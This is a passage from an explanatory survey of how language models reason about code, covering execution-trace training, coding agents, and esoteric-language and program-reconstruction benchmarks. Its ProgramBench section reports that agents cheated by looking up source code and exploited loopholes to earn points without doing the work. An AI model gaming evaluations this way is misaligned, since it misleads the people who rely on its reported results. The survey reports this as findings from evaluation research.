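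| Model | Original code | Rewritten code | Renamed code | All ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 7B | 47.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.5 | 16.8 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 29.7 |

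Rewriting loops, swapping branches and similar changes lowered the scores of both Nemotron models by about 10 points, but those of the general distillations by only 2 to 5. This suggests that specialising in code makes models more sensitive to such changes, but the models also had different parent models and training data, so specialisation may not be the only cause.

The comparison with Qwen2.5 Instruct is closer to like for like. At 14 billion parameters, NVIDIA's training helped on every measure. The model became more sensitive to rewriting, but it was still 12 points ahead of its parent on rewritten code. At 7 billion parameters, the training added 4 points on the published functions and took away 6 on the rewritten ones. The share of functions it got right on all ten new inputs fell from 16.8% to 4.4%, although its average accuracy on those inputs was slightly higher than its parent's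 (43.3% against 41.8%). So the parent was reliably right about some functions and wrong about others, while Nemotron 7B made at least one mistake on nearly all of them. This pattern could come from long reasoning that goes wrong at unpredictable points, or from a poor fit with a prompt that demands only the answer.

Renaming, however, lowered accuracy by about the same 2 to 3 points for Nemotron and its parent at both sizes. Specialised training raised accuracy there without changing how much the names mattered. Other like-for-like comparisons are also mixed. The CodeGen models with extra Python training did worse than their parents on swapped function names, and on static analysis GPT-5-Codex beat GPT-5 only at tracing which functions can reach which.

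### How trace training works

*NExT*, from Google DeepMind, was an early method for training a large model with traces. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) applied it to repairing faulty Python functions in a four-step loop.

1. Software runs the faulty function on a test and writes the changing variable values beside the lines as comments, such as `# (1) odd_list=[]`. The number gives the order of events, and for long loops the comments keep only the first two passes and the last.
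2. The model reads the annotated function, explains the fault in words and writes a repair. It does this many times.
3. The tests run on each repair, and the method keeps only the explanations that led to a working one.
4. The original model is fine-tuned on what remains, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

After training, Google's PaLM 2-L repaired 26.1 percentage points more of the functions on one benchmark and 14.3 points more on another, and it could also repair functions without seeing a trace. But when Ni and colleagues tried a similar loop in which the model wrote only repairs, without explanations, it repaired about as many functions. Most of the gain in repairs therefore seems to come from training on successful attempts. The traces did improve the explanations, since only about 30% had correctly described the fault before training.

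PaLM 2-L read traces made by software, but in later work the model has to produce the trace itself. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) collected about 300,000 Python functions and recorded more than 1.5 million runs on generated inputs. Without training on these runs, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 37.8% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. Fine-tuning on only the inputs and final outputs raised the score to 49.3%. Training the model to write out each line and the variables it changed raised it to 79.7%, close to GPT-4 at the time. Both versions were trained on the same runs, so nearly all of the extra gain came from learning to write out the steps and being allowed to do so.

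Meta built CWM on the same idea at a much larger scale. Meta first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code. A second stage used 5 trillion tokens, about 30% of them data on how programs behave. This data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions and of tests from thousands of real projects, as well as 75 million traces that another model had rewritten as plain descriptions.

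In a typical example, the model is given a function and the point where execution starts, then predicts each line that runs and the resulting variables. For example, this function could be called with the list [3, 5].

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for price in prices:
        s = s + price
    return s
```

| Line that runs | What changes |
|---|---|
| `s = 0` | s is 0 |
| `for price in prices` | price is 3 |
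| `s = s + price` | s is 3 |
| `for price in prices` | price is 5 |
| `s = s + price` | s is 8 |
| `for price in prices` | nothing, because the list has ended |
| `return s` | the function returns 8 |

Training on traces makes next-token prediction directly reward learning the semantics. To write "s is 8", the model has to add 5 to the value it wrote two rows earlier, and it can't get the number from familiarity with functions called `total`. The traces leave out some things a program depends on, such as global variables and effects outside the program.

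### What the traces improved

Meta tested the effect of each kind of data on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. The models shared their first 6 trillion tokens of training and differed only in the next trillion. The table shows the results in percent, and each row adds one kind of data to the row above.

| Data added | CRUXEval outputs | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 45.4 | 14.6 |
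| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| Execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| Recorded sessions of an agent working on projects | 74.5 | 22.1 |

This comparison gives the clearest evidence about trace training because everything else stayed the same. Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points but did not improve the repair of real projects, which improved only with the other two kinds of data. Most of the trace data consists of short Python functions with generated inputs, as does CRUXEval, so the large gain came on a test that closely resembles the training data. SWE-bench Verified also has flaws, but they would not hide a 29-point gain.

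Maimon, Yoran and colleagues at Meta later repeated the experiment on other models in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with and without plain-language descriptions of program runs. With the descriptions, the 3-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score rose from 37.5% to 68.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 48.5% to 75.5%. They then used reinforcement learning to train both versions of each model to predict the outputs of contest programs. On one set of these programs, the descriptions still raised the smaller model's score by 9 points, but the larger model's by only 4. Reinforcement learning on output prediction can apparently teach much of the same skill.

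Not every study finds a benefit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on program repair with five formats of trace, including NExT's. The models mostly did no better on repair, code writing and output prediction than models trained on the same repairs without traces. Two differences from Meta's work could explain this. The study's repair examples included the trace in the question, so the model could ignore it. The trace data also came to only 20 to 33 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what CWM received. Models seem to gain most from traces when they have to write a large number of them.

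Other groups reward models for getting the intermediate steps right. If training rewards only the final output, a model can benefit from a lucky answer, a problem similar to the flawed explanations that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes training that also rewards correct predictions of the next statement and of the variables' values and types. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched 32-billion-parameter models on tests of code reasoning. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) reports that a similar method brought a 7-billion-parameter model past GPT-4o, an old but much larger model, on CRUXEval.

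### Where trace-trained models still fail

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that CWM's remaining errors disproportionately involved text values, which made up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong answers. To find out why, Rahmani built small programs that apply several functions in a row. With five functions, CWM got all 70 programs right when the data were numbers, lists, sets or other types without longer text. With text, it got 75% right with two functions and 25% with five.

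Compounding errors explain only part of the drop. CWM was right 95.3% of the time on single text functions from this set, so five independent steps at that rate would succeed 79% of the time. Rahmani attributes the rest to the model processing text as tokens rather than individual characters. The string "-." is one token on its own, but that token does not occur in the tokenised form of "a-.-.b". The model therefore fails to find the separator when splitting the text, though it may otherwise apply the split operation correctly.

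CWM has a different problem with long runs. Rahmani gave it programs that reassign five variables on every line, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. GPT-5 also got worse as the programs grew. CWM usually failed because it wrote the wrong next line, even though the program was in the prompt. When software supplied the correct line each time, CWM tracked the variables correctly through 128 lines in 90% of cases. Some other runs failed only because a full trace did not fit in the space allowed.

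Keeping a shorter record of execution helps models follow longer runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a model to update a single summary of the program's current state rather than add to a growing history. On simple calculations that repeat many times, this worked for runs of up to 14,000 steps. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) instead trains models to follow a debugger's commands, so that they can step over a function call or go straight to a chosen line and predict the variables there.

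### What carries over to other code

Specialised training transfers modestly to new programming languages. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict outputs and rewards consistent reasoning as well as right answers. Without further training, the model's average accuracy rose by 3.1 points on code reasoning in 17 languages and by 5.3 points on mathematics.

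Gupta and colleagues included traces in 14 languages from the start of training. They had a model add reporting statements to real files, ran the files, and kept 1.3 million whose output was the same every time. Adding these files to the training mixture raised the model's overlap with the true traces from 0.75% to 12.1% on a hard benchmark in the same format and languages. Its score on CRUXEval output prediction, a related task, rose only from 38.5% to 40.8%, and its HumanEval score fell from 42.7% to 40.2%.

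CWM scores 94% on CRUXEval but has a similar limit on longer programs. It predicted only 57.7% of outputs correctly for contest solutions it had written itself. Maimon and colleagues then rewarded it both for solving the problems and for predicting the outputs of such programs, and its prediction accuracy rose to 80.2%. A version trained only on prediction correctly predicted 86.1% of outputs for solutions written by a different model, Qwen3-32B, so the skill did not depend on CWM's own way of writing code.

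Better prediction also helps somewhat with writing code. Maimon and colleagues had a model write several solutions, predict what each would print for the example tests, and submit the one with the most predicted passes. This raised the success rate by 2 to 8 points. When CWM could revise a solution after predicting its results, it solved 63.2% of the problems in one set, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only on solving them. Feedback from running the programs gave 65.3%. Predicting and then revising lowered the scores of models without the special training, by 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B, because their predictions were often wrong or the models ignored them. So the gain depends on having learned to trace, but it is much smaller than the gains in tracing itself.

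None of these results extends to whole projects. Maimon and colleagues limited their method to single-file contest programs, and training on traces did not change CWM's repair score. There is also little evidence that training on single runs teaches a model what is true of all runs. Meta gave CWM 230 Python programs and asked whether each one always finishes. With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, both got 94%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 49% and CWM got 37%, which is less than CWM would have scored by answering that every program finishes.

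### Building the equivalence in

Training a model on renamed copies of a program, all with the same answer, directly targets invariance to names. Results so far are limited. Fine-tuning on placeholders improved small models' performance on misleading names but did not restore their ordinary scores.

A more radical option is to change the network so that it cannot treat certain equivalent programs differently. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, from 2024, did this for the order of statements. Two lines such as `net = 50` and `limit = 10` can change places because neither uses the other's result. The paper's system, SymC, adjusts attention according to a graph of the dependencies between statements. Reordering independent statements then rearranges the network's internal results in the same way and changes nothing else. Without any pretraining, SymC outperformed GPT-4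 and the code models of the time on five program-analysis tasks.

The guarantee covers reordering, but not renaming or converting one kind of loop into another. It also requires the dependences in advance, which a model that reasons about code should be able to work out itself. CWM and its successors kept the ordinary attention mechanism and were trained on data meant to teach them the rules.

### Learning the rules or learning the test

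The argument that training closes the gap rests on making the model write out traces. This training changes what next-token prediction rewards, and the model can apply the resulting skill to functions it has never seen. In Rahmani's test, CWM applied five operations in a row to non-text data without error. Its known failures come from reading characters, copying lines and running out of space, and each has a plausible engineering fix. In these respects, CWM resembles a person who knows the rules but makes mistakes.

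The opposing case is that each kind of training improved results on the tests that most resembled it. Instruction tuning made models better at writing functions but worse at predicting output. Training on traces improved output prediction but not repairs, and models needed contest training to do well on contest programs. On this view, a developer can always improve results on the next benchmark by training on more data of the right kind, but models will still struggle with programs unlike those in any benchmark.

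The two cases agree on most of the numbers but differ on what a model does when its training does not match the task. Settling this would require testing a single model with and without the training, on programs changed in ways the training did not include, and with no further practice before the test. The Nemotron results come closest, and there the answer depended on size. Redefined operators would be a sharper test for models like CWM, but nobody seems to have published one. A model that has written out millions of additions step by step may be better at applying any rule it is given, or it may find it even harder to treat the plus sign as subtraction.

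## Coding agents that can run programs and checkers

Training on traces is meant to teach a model a language's rules, but an agent can use tools that already apply them. For example, it can run `cheapest_at_least` on [3, 1, 9, 5] and read the result, 9, instead of working it out. If an interpreter, a compiler or a type checker does the exact work, it may matter much less that the model does it unreliably.

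Coding models score high when they can use tools. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97%. But that benchmark can't settle whether models can reason about code, because a model that fails only 15 of its 500 tasks must have passed most of the ones that OpenAI's audit found flawed, quite possibly by remembering the original fixes. Tests in rarely used programming languages give better evidence.

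### Write, run, read the error, revise

An agent's basic loop has four steps, shown here with the function from the first section.

1. The agent writes `cheapest_at_least`.
2. It runs the function on an input, say [3, 5, 9] with a floor of 10.
3. It reads the error message, which names an IndexError and the line `return prices[i]`.
4. It adds a check that `i` differs from the length of the list, and runs the function again.

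The model did not have to predict the crash, but it did have to choose to test a floor of 10. The loop also worked only because the program stopped with an error, whereas an unsorted list gives the agent no error to read. A run therefore exposes a fault only if the agent chooses an input that triggers it and either the program stops with an error or the agent has the right answer to compare with the output.

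| Fault | Tool that can expose it | What the agent has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A name that refers to nothing | Linter, or a run that reaches the line | Nothing for the linter |
| A value of the wrong type | Type checker, or a run that reaches the line | Type annotations, in Python |
| An ownership error in Rust | Compiler | Nothing |
| No check for a floor above every price | A run | A floor that high |
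| An unsorted list | A run | An unsorted list and the right answer |
| A copy of a function the project already has | No ordinary test or compiler | Knowledge of the project |
| `minimum` where the project uses `floor` | No ordinary test or compiler | Knowledge of the project |

A proof checker covers every permitted input, but it needs a correct specification, which states what counts as a right answer for all of them.

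Agents leave many less obvious faults in their code. *Senior SWE-Bench*, from the dataset company Snorkel AI, tests whether agents can write features and find bugs while producing code that fits the project's conventions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61.8% of the tasks by the basic measure and 39.3% by a stricter one that the company calls "tasteful".

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested nine models on building 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests on Replit, a platform for building software with agents. A browser agent then worked through 544 test plans as a user would, and a build counted as working only if it passed every plan. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Much of that gap arises because each product has 32 plans on average, and a model that passed each one independently 98% of the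 time would complete only about 52% of products. Over three releases of one model family, the share of working products on the public part of the benchmark rose from 3% to 53%.

### Languages that hardly anyone writes

Esoteric languages are programming languages designed as jokes or puzzles. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five of them to test how well models program when they can't rely on familiar code. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

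- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of numbered cells.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move across it in any direction.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.

This piece of Brainfuck adds the second cell to the first.

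```
>[-<+>]<
```

The first `>` moves to the second cell. The brackets repeat what is between them until the current cell is 0. Each pass subtracts 1 from the second cell, moves left, adds 1 to the first cell and moves back. If the cells start at 2 and 3, three passes leave them at 5 and 0. A complete program that adds two typed numbers is far longer, because input arrives as character codes ("5" arrives as 53) and a cell can't hold more than 255, so the program has to work digit by digit.

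The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, and a solution must pass all six of a problem's tests. The top models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems without examples or more than 8.8% with three worked examples. Either way, the models solved only problems in the easiest quarter.

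Sharma and Chopra also let the models try each problem up to five times, and after each attempt gave them the interpreter's error messages and the program's actual and expected output. With this feedback, GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 80 Befunge-98 problems (11.2%), the best result in the study. Adding a second model as a critic did not improve on this, and neither did planning in pseudocode first. No model solved any Whitespace problem under any condition.

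So running code and revising it did very little on its own. A few months earlier, this result might have seemed to show conclusively that models can program only in languages they have seen a lot of.

### The same problems with a full set of tools

The same group then gave the problems to agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. In each of the other four languages, an agent worked through all 80 problems in one session. It could edit files, run programs without limit and keep what it had written to use on later problems. It could submit three solutions per problem, and the only feedback on each was the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. These are the percentages of problems solved.

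| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

With tools, GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them, at the same reasoning setting in both studies, but tools did not help every model. The six agents all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark shows almost none of the difference between them.

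The strongest agents mostly stopped writing Brainfuck directly and instead wrote programs that generated it, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The prompt did not suggest this approach. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests.

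A small version of such a generator shows why it helps.

```python
cells = {"total": 0, "price": 1}
at = 0
code = ""

def go(name):
    global at, code
    step = cells[name] - at
    code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
    at = cells[name]

def add(source, target):
    global code
    go(source); code += "[-"
    go(target); code += "+"
    go(source); code += "]"
```

Calling `add("price", "total")` produces `>[-<+>]`, the same loop as before. In raw Brainfuck, the programmer has to remember that the price is in cell 1 and that the pointer is now at cell 0. Here `cells` and `at` store those facts, and `go` computes the arrows. If the program later needs another cell between these two, the programmer changes one number and `go` still produces the correct arrows. Opus's library had the same core, plus helpers for copying cells, branching and decimal arithmetic, and Opus reused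 it for the rest of the session.

### What happens without the generator

To test whether generators caused the success, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus fell from 64 to 27. Python was not essential. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus 63 with generators in JavaScript, and they solved 79 and 55 with generators in Rust.

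Part of the drop may come from how the researchers enforced the ban. They took away the agents' shell, the command line through which an agent runs scripts, so the agents also couldn't easily use scripts to check their work. The drop is so large that losing generators probably accounts for most of it. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 at best in the earlier study.

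Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a written summary of the winning strategy: write a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and repair the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of working Python helpers, mostly distilled from Opus's sessions, that contained no solved problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

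| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice had almost no effect. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. So Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the library but not build it, at least on Brainfuck. Haiku could neither use it nor build it.

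Allowing more local runs per problem, from three to unlimited, improved Opus's results on both languages and Sonnet's on Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near the bottom at every setting. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens Sonnet used, so the stronger agents weren't simply using more tokens.

### Is the agent reasoning, or is the tool?

On one reading, the agent reasons about Brainfuck by building a symbolic tool. To write a correct `add` helper, it has to know what the brackets do for every value a cell can hold, and the helper then works wherever it is used. This is closer to reasoning about every possible run of a program than to predicting the result of one run. Programmers similarly use compilers instead of writing machine code by hand, and people don't take writing a compiler as a sign that its author doesn't understand the machine.

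On the other reading, the tool replaces reasoning that the model lacks. The model has seen enormous amounts of Python and moves as much of the problem as it can into that language. It then needs only a handful of short Brainfuck fragments, which it can run and revise until they work. The reference card in the prompt already supplied some of these, with patterns for clearing, copying and adding cells. Without the generator, GPT-5.4 failed 51 problems that it could easily solve in Python.

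The two readings disagree about which part of the work is reasoning. If it is working out what the rules imply and writing that in a form that prevents tracking errors, GPT-5.4 and Opus are good at it. If it is keeping track of hundreds of cells and pointer moves without error, the models are poor at it, as their long traces in PLSemanticsBench already suggested. A generator does the bookkeeping, but the model still needs to know the rules. Haiku had the same reference card, the same library and unlimited runs, and solved only 7 problems. That makes the first reading more convincing for the strongest agents. The second still applies when a model can't run anything, for instance when it has to compare two patches by reading them.

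There is only weak evidence about how often the agents' helpers were right before their first run. In the sessions with at most 30 local runs per problem, Opus most often solved a Brainfuck problem within three runs, though by then it was usually building on helpers it had already debugged.

Brainfuck generators exist in public code, so the models may also have recalled them. Recall is a less likely explanation for results on TIS-100, a puzzle game in which players program a grid of twelve tiny processors, each with room for 15 lines. Players have spent a decade shortening and speeding up their solutions on a public leaderboard. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. On 18 of the 55 puzzles, the models found 133 new best trade-offs between speed, processors used and program length, including three outright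 speed records. They can't have recalled solutions better than any that players had published, although they may have drawn on the published ones. Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs.

### Where understanding still limits agents

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, looked for work that tools don't make easy. Their framework, CABRA, generates Python programs from scratch as networks of functions that call each other. The model must then make a specified change, such as deleting functions that nothing calls or passing a new parameter down through all the functions that need it.

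Each task can grow in four ways, from 5 units to 200: more functions to edit, more irrelevant functions to search through, more instructions to follow, or more steps to trace before it is clear whether a block of code runs. The last of these is output prediction inside an editing task. Eight models without tools and six agents working in GitHub's Copilot attempted the 6,840 generated tasks.

Without tools, every model got worse as the tasks grew. The agents stayed nearly perfect on three of the four dimensions because they wrote scripts. They used text search to find names, moved parameters with a program that parses Python, and ran the function whose result they needed. On tasks larger than 100 units, GPT-5.4 mini with tools beat the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them, so a model's own limits matter little for this kind of exact work once it has an interpreter. On the fourth dimension, following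 a long list of instructions, every agent except Claude Opus 4.7 became less accurate when given 200 instructions.

Balepur and colleagues then designed a task that is harder to solve with a script. The agent receives two classes that do nearly the same calculation and must move everything they share into a common parent class.

```python
class North:
    def run(self, a, b):
        x = a + b
        y = 3 * x
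        z = y - b
        return z

class South:
    def run(self, a, b):
        u = b + a
        v = u + u + u
        w = v + b
        return w
```

The first two lines of each calculation are equivalent across the classes, although no line looks the same, and only the third computes something different. The right answer moves the first two lines into the parent class and leaves one line in each class. The real tasks had 5 to 200 lines per class. The generator disguised the shared lines by renaming variables, reordering, splitting or merging lines, swapping terms, and writing 3a as a + a + a.

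Here the agents' accuracy did fall as the classes grew, and it fell further when the classes differed in three or five places instead of one. When the researchers removed one of the five disguises at a time, accuracy rose most when they left the variable names unchanged. So names still mislead agents that have an interpreter.

In over 90% of cases the agent's code still behaved correctly, and the agent usually failed because it had left too many lines in the separate classes. Tests don't catch this error, because they still pass when two classes contain the same calculation written differently. Accuracy was much higher when the researchers told the agents that there was exactly one difference, probably because the agents then knew when they hadn't finished.

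A script could also do part of this work by running both calculations on the same random numbers and checking which lines produce equal values. Lines that depend on an earlier difference would need some extra care. This task, too, may therefore partly measure whether an agent knows which experiment to run.

Balepur and colleagues also looked for the effect in real projects, using published records of six models on SWE-bench Verified. A small model sorted the agents' actions into reading, analysing, searching, editing and testing. Success had a correlation of −0.200 with the number of reading and analysing actions and −0.159 with the number of lines edited. This only weakly supports the paper's title, because the correlations account for about 4% and 2.5% of the variation, and the difference between them is smaller still. An agent may also read more because it is already struggling. The merging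 task is better evidence because the researchers controlled its size, but its programs are artificial.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Coding agents can run the code they write, but they usually don't know the correct output to compare against. When the task is to reproduce an existing program, the agent can get the correct output for any input by running the original. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a finished program that they could run but not read, along with its user documentation, and asked them to write new source code that behaves the same way, in any language. The 200 programs come from open-source projects and range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines.

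The agent had no internet access and a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then compared the agent's version with the original. Another agent had written these tests by probing the original program and reading its source. A task counted as solved only if every test passed.

None of the nine models solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Some of the failure was due to a lack of persistence. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls per task, compared with 93 for Opus 4.7 and 475 for Sonnet 4.6. It ran here at its default reasoning setting, but it had been nearly perfect in the esoteric languages at a very high setting.

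On 12 May, six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two high reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. The Python version can't have been copied from memory, because all the original programs are in compiled languages. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, reported that AI can reimplement entire programs without access to their source code.

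An agent in this position can check anything, so it is limited by which questions it thinks to ask. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, the frontier agents that Yang and colleagues analysed spent 23 to 34% of their actions probing the original program. Vetto also found defects in the original benchmark, and the revised set tries to avoid them by removing duplicate tests and closing loopholes that let an agent earn points without doing the work. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, automated judges flagged 20 to 36% of runs by the three stronger models tested as cheating, mostly for looking up the source code.

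Reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program works, often involves reading its machine code. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had experts write 19 private programs averaging 16,900 lines and add protections against analysis. The best of five frontier models scored 61.4% and fully solved 31.5%. The group suspects pattern-matching because the agents, unlike people, did about as well whatever optimisation settings the compiler had used. That inference is odd because optimisation changes a program's machine code but not what the program does, so we would hope that an agent following the program's behaviour would do equally well at any setting. The result would count against the agents only if they were ignoring the code and guessing from something else, such as the text messages inside the program.

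Hobbyists rebuilding commercial video games have a better check than ProgramBench provides. In the strictest projects, the reconstructed source must compile to the same bytes as the original game, so an agent can test one function at a time and see where it differs from the original. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that hobbyists using AI were doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that month that it was closing, and blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the agents' success to the automatic comparison with the original.

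A byte-for-byte match shows only that the reconstructed code does the same thing as the original. Compilers normally discard the names of local variables, so a reconstruction can match even if it names them all `var0`, `var1` and so on. Someone who wants to change the game still has to work out which variable holds the player's health.
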